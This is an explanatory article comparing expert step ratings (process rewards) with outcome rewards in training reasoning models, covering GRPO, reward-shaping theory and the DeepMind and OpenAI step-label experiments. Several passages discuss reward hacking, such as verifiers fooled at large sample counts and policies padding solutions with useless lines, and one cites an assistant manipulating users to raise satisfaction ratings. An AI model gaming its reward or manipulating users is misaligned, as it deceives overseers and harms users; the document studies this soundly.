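# Expert step ratings and outcome rewards in training reasoning models

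## The two kinds of reward and how they train a model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, some procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, such as whether an answer matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. A *process reward* rates each intermediate step of a solution, typically based on an expert's opinion of whether the step is sound. Most evidence comparing the two comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can check results easily. It is much less clear whether this evidence applies to scientific research, where results come late and experts disagree about what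 a good step looks like.

### How a model writes a solution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Two runs on the same problem therefore usually give different solutions. For mathematics, researchers get the model to write each step on its own line and the answer on the last line. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a *policy*, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. Here, each action is the next step of the solution, which the policy chooses based on the problem and the steps so far.

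Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a problem that makes a convenient example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Call it x. The answer is 14, since 14/35 = 2/5. Four attempts might run like this:

| | A: sound | B: one slip | C: two slips that cancel | D: slip at the end |
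|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | x/(3x−7) = 2/5 | x/(3x−7) = 2/5 | x/(3x−7) = 2/5 | x/(3x−7) = 2/5 |
| Step 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 5x = 6x + 14 | 5x = 6x − 14 |
| Step 3 | −x = −14 | −x = −7 | −x = 14 | −x = −14 |
| Step 4 | x = 14 | x = 7 | x = 14 | x = −14 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Step labels | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |

In B the writer forgets to double the 7. In C the writer changes a minus to a plus at step 2, then drops a minus sign at step 4, which happens to restore the right answer.

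A and C get the same outcome reward as each other, although C is wrong from its second line on. B and D also get the same reward as each other, although D is right until its last line. Researchers who want to measure errors in the reasoning as well as in the answer report two error rates. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains a wrong step. If the four attempts were answers to four separate problems, final-answer error (B and D, out of all four) and trace error (C, out of A and C) would both be 50 per cent.

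A *step label* marks one step as correct or incorrect, whether a person or a program assigns it. Labellers need a convention for the steps after a mistake. Step 3 of B, for example, is valid algebra on a false equation, so a labeller could justify marking it correct or incorrect. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then counted that step and every later one as incorrect. The table uses this convention. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first incorrect step.

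### Models that stand in for the check

Training problems have answer keys, but the problems users bring do not, and paying experts to read every line a model writes during training would be too expensive. A second model can do the scoring in both cases.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution ends in a correct result. The idea goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, who called it a verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The name ORM came a year later, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps. For every training problem, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions from a language model, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. They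 acknowledged that solutions like C would be marked correct.

An ORM usually gives a probability after every token, even though each training solution has only one label. During training, the target for every token of C is 1, even for the tokens of 5x = 6x + 14. But an ORM learns from thousands of solutions, and a line like that mostly precedes a wrong answer, so a good ORM should give C a low probability after step 2, whatever C's own label. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers trained to predict at every token eventually outperformed those trained to predict only at the end. They guessed that the extra predictions push the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

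A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from step labels and scores each step. Its target for the second step of C is "incorrect", whatever the final answer is. Some PRMs learn from *rollout labels*, which are estimates rather than labels given by people. Researchers make these estimates by having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are treated as probabilities. If a PRM gives the steps of A 0.99, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.98, the product is 0.90. If the second score were 0.05 instead, as it might be for C, the product would fall to 0.05. The product also shrinks with length, from 0.92 for four steps at 0.98 to 0.67 for twenty. The main alternative, taking the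 lowest step score, avoids this drawback, but the product did best in Lightman and colleagues' own comparison.

### Choosing among finished solutions

The simpler way to use a reward leaves the policy unchanged. *Best-of-N selection* samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. With N = 100, Cobbe and colleagues gained about as much as they would have from a language model 30 times larger. Researchers usually compare the method with majority voting, which samples N solutions and returns the most common final answer, without using a reward model.

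Best-of-N selection also tests the reward model. Lightman and colleagues used it to compare how often different reward models picked correct answers, with the solution-writing model held fixed. Their results therefore concern selection, not reinforcement learning.

With a smaller verifier, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined. They suggested that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. This is a mild case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. It is mild because the policy does not learn from the verifier's error, as it would under reinforcement learning.

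### Changing the policy

Reinforcement learning feeds the reward back into the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the common family of methods to one line:

change in the model ∝ (how good the action was) × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

A positive score makes the action more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely. The score is normally an *advantage*, which measures how much better a step or solution does than the average alternative from the same point. Subtracting the average matters because a raw reward of 1 provides little information on a problem that the model nearly always solves.

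The methods differ mainly in how they estimate that average. Older ones train a further network, the critic, to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the average from a group of solutions to the same problem. The saving is large, because a critic is typically as big as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out. For a group of G solutions with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

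Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

and every token of the solution receives it. In *DeepSeekMath* the group had 64 solutions and a reward model supplied the rewards. Other work uses a plain check. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

If A to D form a group of four under such a check, their rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. (The standard deviation here is computed by dividing by the group size. Some implementations, including a worked example in a Hugging Face course, divide by one less, which would give advantages of ±0.87.) If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each failure's −0.58, so a rare success counts for more.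 If all four had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. For this reason, the training runs in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) use only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

*DeepSeekMath* also gives a step version. A PRM scores every step of every solution, the algorithm normalises all these scores together, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. With the step labels from the table as scores (1 for a tick, 0 for a cross), the two versions give:

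| Advantage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome version, all steps | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Step version, step 1 | +3.53 | −2.52 | −2.52 | +1.51 |
| Step version, step 2 | +2.65 | −3.40 | −3.40 | +0.63 |
| Step version, step 3 | +1.76 | −2.27 | −2.27 | −0.25 |
| Step version, step 4 | +0.88 | −1.13 | −1.13 | −1.13 |

The two versions use different scales, so only the signs and the pattern within each version are informative. Step 1 is identical in all four solutions, and the pushes on it add up to zero under both versions. At step 2, the false line 5x = 6x + 14 in C becomes more likely under the outcome version and less likely under the step version. The correct line 5x = 6x − 14 appears in A and D. The two pushes on it cancel under the outcome version, but both are positive under the step version.

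With enough samples, an outcome reward can also train the model to avoid a wrong step. Most solutions that contain 5x = 6x + 14 end in a wrong answer, so over many groups the model becomes less likely to write that line. But the signal is noisier than step ratings, and it never corrects bad reasoning that reliably ends in right answers.

In the step version, step 3 of D receives −0.25 even though it is correct, because the sum includes the mistake after it. Summing over all remaining steps also allows reward hacking, since a policy can collect more reward by adding easy, correct but useless lines.

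### Three differences in one contrast

In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought made the broader case for supervising steps in their essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They claimed almost no new ideas and mainly credited Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato for any there were. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those where people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning directly, to those where training optimises the whole system for its final results. In one of their examples, an outcome-based adviser on business decisions learns from returns and comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight, while a process-based adviser imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand.

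Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred supervising process to supervising outcomes for two reasons. First, outcome data are expensive or impossible to get for long-range forecasting, policy or theoretical research. Second, a capable enough system trained on an outcome measure will eventually find ways to game it.

The business example runs several things together, and so does much of the later literature. "Process against outcome" can refer to any of three differences:

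- **Frequency**: whether feedback comes at each step or once per solution.
- **Judge**: whether an expert or an automatic check produces the feedback. For a reward model, the judge is whoever or whatever produced the labels it learned from.
- **Criterion**: whether the feedback measures if a step is sound, or if it led to success.

The familiar pairing sets expert labels on every step against one automatic check of the answer, and it changes all three at once. Other combinations are possible, and most of them are in use:

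| Feedback | Frequency | Judge | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the answer key | once | automatic | success |
| Expert's step labels | each step | expert | soundness |
| Rollout labels | each step | automatic | success |
| Expert's grade for a whole proof | once | expert | soundness |
| Formal proof checker | each step | automatic | soundness |

When a PRM built on expert labels beats an ORM built on answer checks, we can't tell why from that comparison alone. The experts may have noticed bad reasoning behind right answers, or feedback at every step might have helped no matter who gave it. If the second explanation is right, developers could replace the experts with something cheaper. To separate the two explanations, a study has to vary one of the three differences and hold the other two fixed. Lightman and colleagues did this in one experiment, where the same judge supplied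 either step labels or a single verdict per solution.

Of the three, the criterion is the hardest to keep distinct. Lambert notes that PRM labels tend to record whether a step is correct rather than whether the model is on the right path, but the instructions for human labellers mix the two. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it was false or if it would have to be undone to reach the correct solution, and the second test is a judgement about success. Lightman and colleagues labelled a correct step positive only if it moved the solution forward, and neutral otherwise. In school algebra, an expert can quickly judge both soundness and progress, and the two rarely conflict. They often conflict in research, where a careful experiment can lead nowhere and a poorly argued hunch can turn out to be right.

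## What theory says a step rating can add

Most theoretical work on process and outcome rewards varies how often the model gets feedback and keeps the criterion fixed. When a ten-step solution fails, an outcome reward doesn't identify which step was wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A step label identifies the mistake, and Lightman and colleagues used this to explain the advantage of step labels in their experiments.

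### How much information a label carries

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each correct with probability 0.9 independently of the others, and the answer is right only if all ten are correct. Information theory measures the average information in a label in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the label's possible values have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the average is −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, so a label that nearly always has the same value carries very little information.

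The answer is right with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, so the outcome label carries

−0.349 log₂ 0.349 − 0.651 log₂ 0.651 = 0.93 bits.

The place of the first error has eleven possible values: one of the ten steps, or no error at all. Imagine a labeller who reads from the top and stops at the first mistake. Each step the labeller reads turns out correct or incorrect with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which is worth 0.469 bits. The labeller reads 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.51 steps on average, and 0.469 × 6.51 = 3.05 bits. The same calculation for easier and harder problems gives:

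| Chance that a step is correct | Chance that the answer is right | Outcome label (bits) | Place of first error (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.93 | 3.05 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.19 | 2.85 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 179 |

Step labels have their largest relative advantage on hard problems, mainly because outcome labels provide almost no information there. At 0.7, about 97 attempts in 100 fail, so another failure is expected. In GRPO with groups of eight solutions, about 80 per cent of groups contain only failures at 0.7 and so give no signal, compared with 3 per cent at 0.9.

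The assumptions mostly favour step labels. Real steps are not independent, since one misreading of the problem can spoil all ten. Two errors can cancel, as in attempt C. Labellers also make mistakes, which lowers the information in their labels. Checking an answer takes almost no effort, while a labeller has to read six or seven steps on average when each step has a 0.9 chance of being correct. At that rate, four answer checks on separate solutions give more information (3.7 bits) than one step label, and at 0.7 it takes sixteen checks.

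### Recovering step rewards from outcomes

More bits of feedback don't necessarily make learning much easier. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare two datasets of the same finished solutions, one with a reward for every step and the other with only the sum of those rewards. They prove that learning from the sums is no harder than learning from the separate rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, provided that the data adequately cover the relevant cases.

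The step rewards are defined so that they always add up to the outcome reward. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an expert who marks down a right answer reached by luck.

The method is simple. From a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the learner picks the function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then passes those step rewards to any algorithm that needs them. When the learner uses the fitted rewards to predict a policy's average total reward, the error is at most about

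H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded solutions, |R| is the number of candidate functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes four times as many solutions, and doubling the number of steps can take eight times as many to keep the same error.

C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any step from any position more often than that step occurs there in the recorded data. If the new policy takes a step that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the guarantee is void.

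Theorists had expected outcome data to require coverage of whole solutions, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks evenly at random between two options at each of ten steps, while the new policy always takes the first option. Suppose also that a position is just the number of steps taken so far. Each step the new policy takes is twice as common under it as in the data, so the theorem uses C = 2. Covering whole solutions would involve a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because the new policy produces its complete solution that many times as often as it appears in the data.

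The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A fitted reward function might overrate step 3 by 0.4 and underrate step 7 by 0.4, and its totals would still be correct. Jia and colleagues handle this with the Markov property, which means that what can follow from a position does not depend on how the solution reached it. Consider a case where two beginnings reach the same position, two endings leave it, and the data contain all four combinations. If all four totals are correct, the two beginnings must have the same error, and both endings must have its exact opposite. The errors will therefore still cancel however the new policy combines these beginnings and endings.

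When the totals are only approximately correct, the argument still holds for positions that appear often in the data. The other positions are rare in the data, and coverage means the new policy reaches them at most C times as often as the data do. Most of its solutions therefore include none of them, and the error in the total stays small.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between outcome and process supervision in experiments probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in outcomes. This conclusion seems too strong for language models, for three reasons.

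- **Polynomial factors can be large.** For ten steps, H³ is 1,000. This is part of an upper bound, not a measured gap, but it leaves plenty of room for the fifteenfold difference in the table.
- **Hard problems still have a large C.** If each step in the data is correct with probability 0.7, only one solution in 35 reaches the end without an error. C is then at least 35 for a policy that never errs. The known guarantees for step rewards get worse with C too, so the theorem puts the two kinds of feedback on a similar footing without making either cheap.
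- **A language model's position is normally the whole text so far.** Two different beginnings then never meet, and C becomes as large as the coefficient for whole solutions, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss preference training. Both guarantees can then grow exponentially with length. The theorem would be more useful if the learner could treat different texts as one position, such as two derivations that both arrive at 5x = 6x − 14.

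The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, whereas a reasoning model in reinforcement learning usually generates its own. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies that case. Under a similar coverage condition, its outcome-only algorithm needs only about H times as many attempts as a standard step-reward algorithm. The algorithm has to fit the rewards and plan the exploration together. Fitting a reward function first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck where it collects no informative data.

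Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which outcome rewards work far worse than step rewards. The rewards depend on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees step rewards can get within ε of the best policy after roughly d²/ε² attempts, while one that sees only totals needs a number that grows exponentially with d. This is because the step rewards have a simple structure, which adding them together hides. In theory, then, outcome rewards can nearly match step rewards when coverage makes the problem learnable, but can do much worse when learning depends on the structure of the individual rewards.

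### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Step rewards can also do harm, because they can change which policy scores best, as they do when they make padding profitable. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every partial solution s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns

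F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the step simply earns the change in potential. Take a three-step solution whose potential starts at 0.5:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Step reward | | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The rewards add up to −0.5, the last potential minus the first, because the values in between cancel, or "telescope". If every finished solution has potential 0, the extra rewards add −0.5 to every attempt at this problem, right or wrong. A right solution then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a wrong one scores −0.5. The gap is still 1, so the best policy is still the one with the most right answers. But the learner now gets a negative reward at step 2, where the potential fell. Padding adds nothing to the score, since a line that leaves the potential unchanged has a reward of zero, and a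 detour that raises the potential by 0.2 is followed by an equal loss.

Ng and colleagues attributed some well-known "bugs" in earlier reward designs to rewards that did not have this form. They also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the problem.

A natural potential is the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer on outcomes to estimate this chance, then uses the relative change between steps to locate the first error. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* estimates the chance before and after each new token or step and uses that difference for reinforcement learning.

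The same idea explains a second result by Jia and colleagues, that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal PRM. Suppose the potential of an unfinished solution is a reference policy's chance of finishing it correctly, and the outcome reward is added to the last step. Each step's total reward is then its advantage under the reference policy. Over a whole solution, these advantages add up, on average, to the success rate of the policy being trained minus that of the reference policy. The reference policy's success rate is fixed, so the policy that collects the most advantage also gets the most right answers.

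The reference policy can in principle be a poor one, but if it almost never succeeds, its advantages are near zero almost everywhere and give the learner little guidance.

The reward for a step must subtract the chance of success before the step from the chance after it. Many systems use only the chance after it, called the step's Q-value, and Jia and colleagues prove that this can select the wrong policy. For example, suppose a problem takes two steps, and the first can be bold or safe. After the bold step, the reference policy succeeds half the time, but a better second step would always succeed. After the safe step, the chance of success is 80 per cent whatever the second step is.

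| | Q-value of opening | Q-value of best second step | Sum | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold opening | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Safe opening | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values chooses the safe opening and loses a fifth of its right answers. Summing advantages instead gives the bold opening and its best second step 0.2 more than the safe pair, which is the true difference.

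Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRL*, derive step rewards from a different starting point. Many training runs maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's solutions, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two models give a solution. The best policy π* for this combined objective multiplies each solution's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the solution's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

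r = constant + β log(π*(solution) / π_ref(solution))

with the same constant for every solution to the problem. A solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. Each step's reward is its own term, β log(π*(step) / π_ref(step)). A step earns a positive reward if the improved model writes it more often than the reference model does.

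For example, suppose β = 0.5 and the reference model solves a problem half the time. The best policy, π*, solves it 88 per cent of the time. The step rewards add up to +0.28 for every right solution and −0.72 for every wrong one, so the gap is again exactly 1. π* is unknown during training, so a practical algorithm has to approximate it.

Yao and colleagues report that PRL improved both average accuracy over n attempts and the share of problems solved at least once in n attempts. PRL gets its step signals from the outcome reward, without a separately trained reward model, so this improvement supports Jia and colleagues' view that better algorithms can get more out of outcomes. It isn't evidence about expert ratings, because PRL doesn't use them.

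### Sound steps and useful steps

All of these theorems use success as the criterion, so they don't account for whether the steps are correct. Attempt C from the fraction problem, for example, reaches the right answer through two mistakes. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 0.5 at the start and after step 1, falls to 0.05 when the false line 5x = 6x + 14 appears, and stays there until the second mistake restores the right answer. If the last step also receives the outcome reward, the four steps earn 0, −0.45, 0 and +0.95, so the second mistake earns the largest reward. The total is +0.5, the same as for the flawless attempt A, and no choice of potential can make the two totals differ.

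An expert can easily tell sound reasoning from unsound reasoning. But adding the expert's ratings to the outcome reward may then change which policy is best, by the converse of the reward-shaping theorem, which Ng and colleagues also proved. A developer who wants sound reasoning may add the ratings for exactly this reason, but the policy with the highest combined reward may give fewer right answers.

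The two criteria can also disagree without any false algebra. Here are two possible steps in the fraction problem, with made-up chances of success:

| Step | Expert's view | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5x = 6x − 14, double both sides: 10x = 12x − 28 | Sound | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "The denominator is probably 35" | Unsupported | 0.5 | 0.95 | +0.45 |

Doubling both sides is correct but doesn't bring the solver closer to the answer. The guess about the denominator leads directly to 14/35 = 2/5, though no argument supports it. A PRM that reproduces the expert's judgment of soundness would rate the doubling higher, while one that estimates advantages would rate the guess higher.

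Advantages also depend on which model is solving the problem. A strong model may notice a false line and repair it, so its chance of success barely falls. A weak model may fail after a correct line because it cannot work out how to continue. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) objects to rollout labels for this reason, arguing that a step's correctness should not depend on the policy. It finds that rollout labels reward some incorrect steps and penalise some correct ones. Jia and colleagues' theorem allows any reference policy because it guarantees only more right answers. That is enough for someone who needs only the numerator, and the lucky guess then deserves its reward, but someone who needs a derivation that others can check also needs a judgement of whether the steps are sound.

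## The two experiments with human step labels

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps of model-written solutions, then compared those labels with checks of the final answer. In 2022 the DeepMind team found little difference in final answers, but a year later the OpenAI team found a clear advantage for step labels. Both experiments predate the long reinforcement learning runs that now produce reasoning models, so their scores are out of date. The design of each comparison still matters because, in both, information about outcomes influenced the step labels or the model that learned from them.

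### Grade-school problems at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. They gave one version of the model, the few-shot version, five worked examples in its prompt and no other human reasoning. They trained the other version by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. The team counted SFT as process-based feedback because it teaches the model every step, although it involves no ratings.

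Some versions then went through a simple kind of reinforcement learning called expert iteration. The model writes many solutions, a filter picks some of them, the model trains to imitate those, and the cycle repeats. There were three filters:

- The answer check keeps solutions with the right final answer.
- The ORM filter scores 96 complete solutions and keeps the best one.
- The PRM filter scores 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the best one, and continues from there until it reaches an answer.

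The PRM needed step labels from people. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a test in which they had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. The team later dropped four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with the others. That left 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 step labels. The annotators could see GSM8K's own solution next to the model's. They labelled only problems on which the SFT model's majority answer was wrong, because the team wanted to spend its limited budget on difficult problems.

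At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. Methods without a reward model selected the most common answer. Methods with one added up the scores of the solutions that gave each answer, selected the answer with the highest total, and output the highest-scoring solution with that answer. To measure trace error, two annotators read each of 200 solutions with correct answers per method.

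| Start | Reinforcement learning with | Choice among 96 | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%), with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | none | majority | 41.5 | not measured |
| Few-shot | answer check | majority | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT | none | majority | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| SFT | answer check | majority | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Few-shot | none | ORM | 27.8 | not measured |
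| Few-shot | answer check | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| SFT | none | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT | none | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| SFT | answer check | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Few-shot | ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| SFT | ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT | PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

The few-shot model with answer-check training had a final-answer error rate of 23.5 per cent, close to the SFT model's 22.3 per cent. It also needed much less human input, because an answer is one to four tokens long, while a written solution takes hundreds.

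The model trained with the answer check reasoned worse, with a trace error of 19.8 per cent against 11.4 per cent. The check keeps every solution that ends correctly, so the model also learns to imitate the mistakes in those solutions. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", then gave the correct answer, 12.

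Most of the advantage of "process-based" methods in the table comes from imitating human solutions rather than from human step labels. Among the SFT models without reinforcement learning, replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered final-answer error by 0.7 points, or about nine problems in 1,319, and trace error by 0.9 points, or about two solutions in 200. With reinforcement learning, the ORM did slightly better than the PRM on both measures. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

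The two reinforcement learning rows don't isolate the effect of the labels either, because the ORM filter chose among whole solutions and the PRM filter chose step by step. When each model wrote a single solution, always taking the most probable next token, final-answer error was 31.2 per cent after training with the ORM, 34.4 per cent with the PRM and 35.0 per cent with the answer check. The step-by-step search may have worsened the PRM's result. When Uesato and colleagues tried that kind of search at test time, it increased errors by about one percentage point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Often all 96 candidates for a step contained the same mistake, so even a perfect reward model would have had no correct step to choose.

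### Why the ORM learned to check steps

The most surprising result came from the few-shot model trained with an ORM. Its trace error was only 5.5 per cent, though it had no step labels and no human solutions beyond the five in its prompt. The ORM had been trained only on labels from answer checks, but on a validation set of 162 solutions its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time and with the answer-check labels only 77 per cent of the time.

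Part of this gap follows from how the labels are assigned. Attempt D at the fraction problem is correct until its last line. The answer check labels all four of its steps incorrect, while an annotator labels only the fourth incorrect. Because the first three steps contain no error, an ORM scoring D after step 3 should predict success, which matches the annotator's label for that step but not the answer check's.

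But the ORM's predictions were also closer to the annotators' labels than to the outcome labels when Uesato and colleagues looked only at last steps. At the last step, the two kinds of label differ only for solutions like C, which reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The team suspected that the model could recognise a correct step more easily than it could work out the answer internally. Their trace error results support this. Choosing solutions with the ORM instead of by majority vote cut the SFT model's trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent. Trace error counts only solutions with right answers, so a reward model that only recognised right answers could not have lowered it.

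This would also explain why training with the ORM gave fewer wrong answers than training directly on the answer check, even though the ORM only estimates what the answer check measures exactly. Unlike the answer check, such an ORM gives lucky solutions lower scores.

The team warned against generalising from this. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict whether answers are correct also learns a lot about steps. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the measured result. Their example was an assistant that gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. An ORM trained on those ratings would learn to give manipulation high scores.

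When the SFT model with PRM selection could decline the 30 per cent of problems with the lowest scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1 per cent to 2.7 per cent on the rest, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was only threefold for the few-shot model trained on answers. Uesato and colleagues suggested that reward models give better confidence estimates when the intermediate steps are reliable, but they didn't test this explanation. The type of feedback made no noticeable difference on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset, where every method they tried got 63 to 68 per cent wrong.

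### Annotators disagreed about right answers

The ranges in the table show how uncertain the trace error rates are. The lower figure is the share of solutions in which both annotators found a mistake, and the upper figure is the share in which at least one did. For the few-shot model trained on answers, the range is 7.9 to 31.7 per cent. Both figures are higher than the SFT model's, so it is fairly certain that the few-shot model makes more trace errors, but not how many more. The four methods between 3.4 and 3.8 per cent are indistinguishable.

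Annotators agreed on 87 per cent of these solutions, but they judged most of them correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 80 per cent. Uesato and colleagues also printed five randomly chosen solutions that annotators had marked as having a right answer but wrong reasoning. The team considered one of the five correct, although the annotator had objected to a blank line.

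For the first mistake in the training solutions, kappa was 0.915, which is somewhat too high because the team had used the same solutions to remove unreliable annotators. The task was also different. Still, Uesato and colleagues saw a real difference between the two cases. A solution with a wrong answer often contains one fairly obvious mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle. The annotators agreed much less in the second case, where an expert could add the most to an answer check.

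### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues collected about 80 times as many step labels as the other experiment, using models based on GPT-4 and competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough training problems, they moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500. They released PRM800K publicly, and later researchers used it to train and check their own PRMs.

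Labellers first had to answer 30 screening questions in which the researchers had already identified the wrong steps. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time could join. The researchers kept mixing such questions into the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

At first, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point in a solution and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and many solutions became long series of reasonable remarks that made little progress. The team soon switched to having labellers review complete solutions written in advance and stop at the first incorrect step.

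Stopping at the first mistake also made the comparison with outcome labels simpler. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is correct. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. The earlier information calculation covers this second case. Labelling later steps would have given the PRM a larger advantage and cost more.

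The team also chose which solutions to label, over ten rounds. In each round, their latest PRM ranked a new batch of solutions, and labellers received the highest-ranked ones with wrong final answers. The PRM must have misrated at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. As a result, only 14 per cent of the solutions in the dataset end in a correct answer.

For the ORM, the team used 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, which made a training set about ten times as large as the PRM's. The test was best-of-N selection. With 1,860 solutions to choose from for each problem, Lightman and colleagues report these results:

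| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% |

The PRM solved 29 more of the 500 problems than the ORM did, and its lead grew as N increased. It was ahead at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM, but not the PRM, did slightly worse with more solutions to choose from. This is the same mild reward hacking that Cobbe and colleagues saw with their verifier.

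Neutral steps were correct but made no progress, and how the team treated them hardly affected selection. Counting them as good gave the best result, 78.2 per cent, while counting them as bad gave 77.4 per cent, a difference of four problems.

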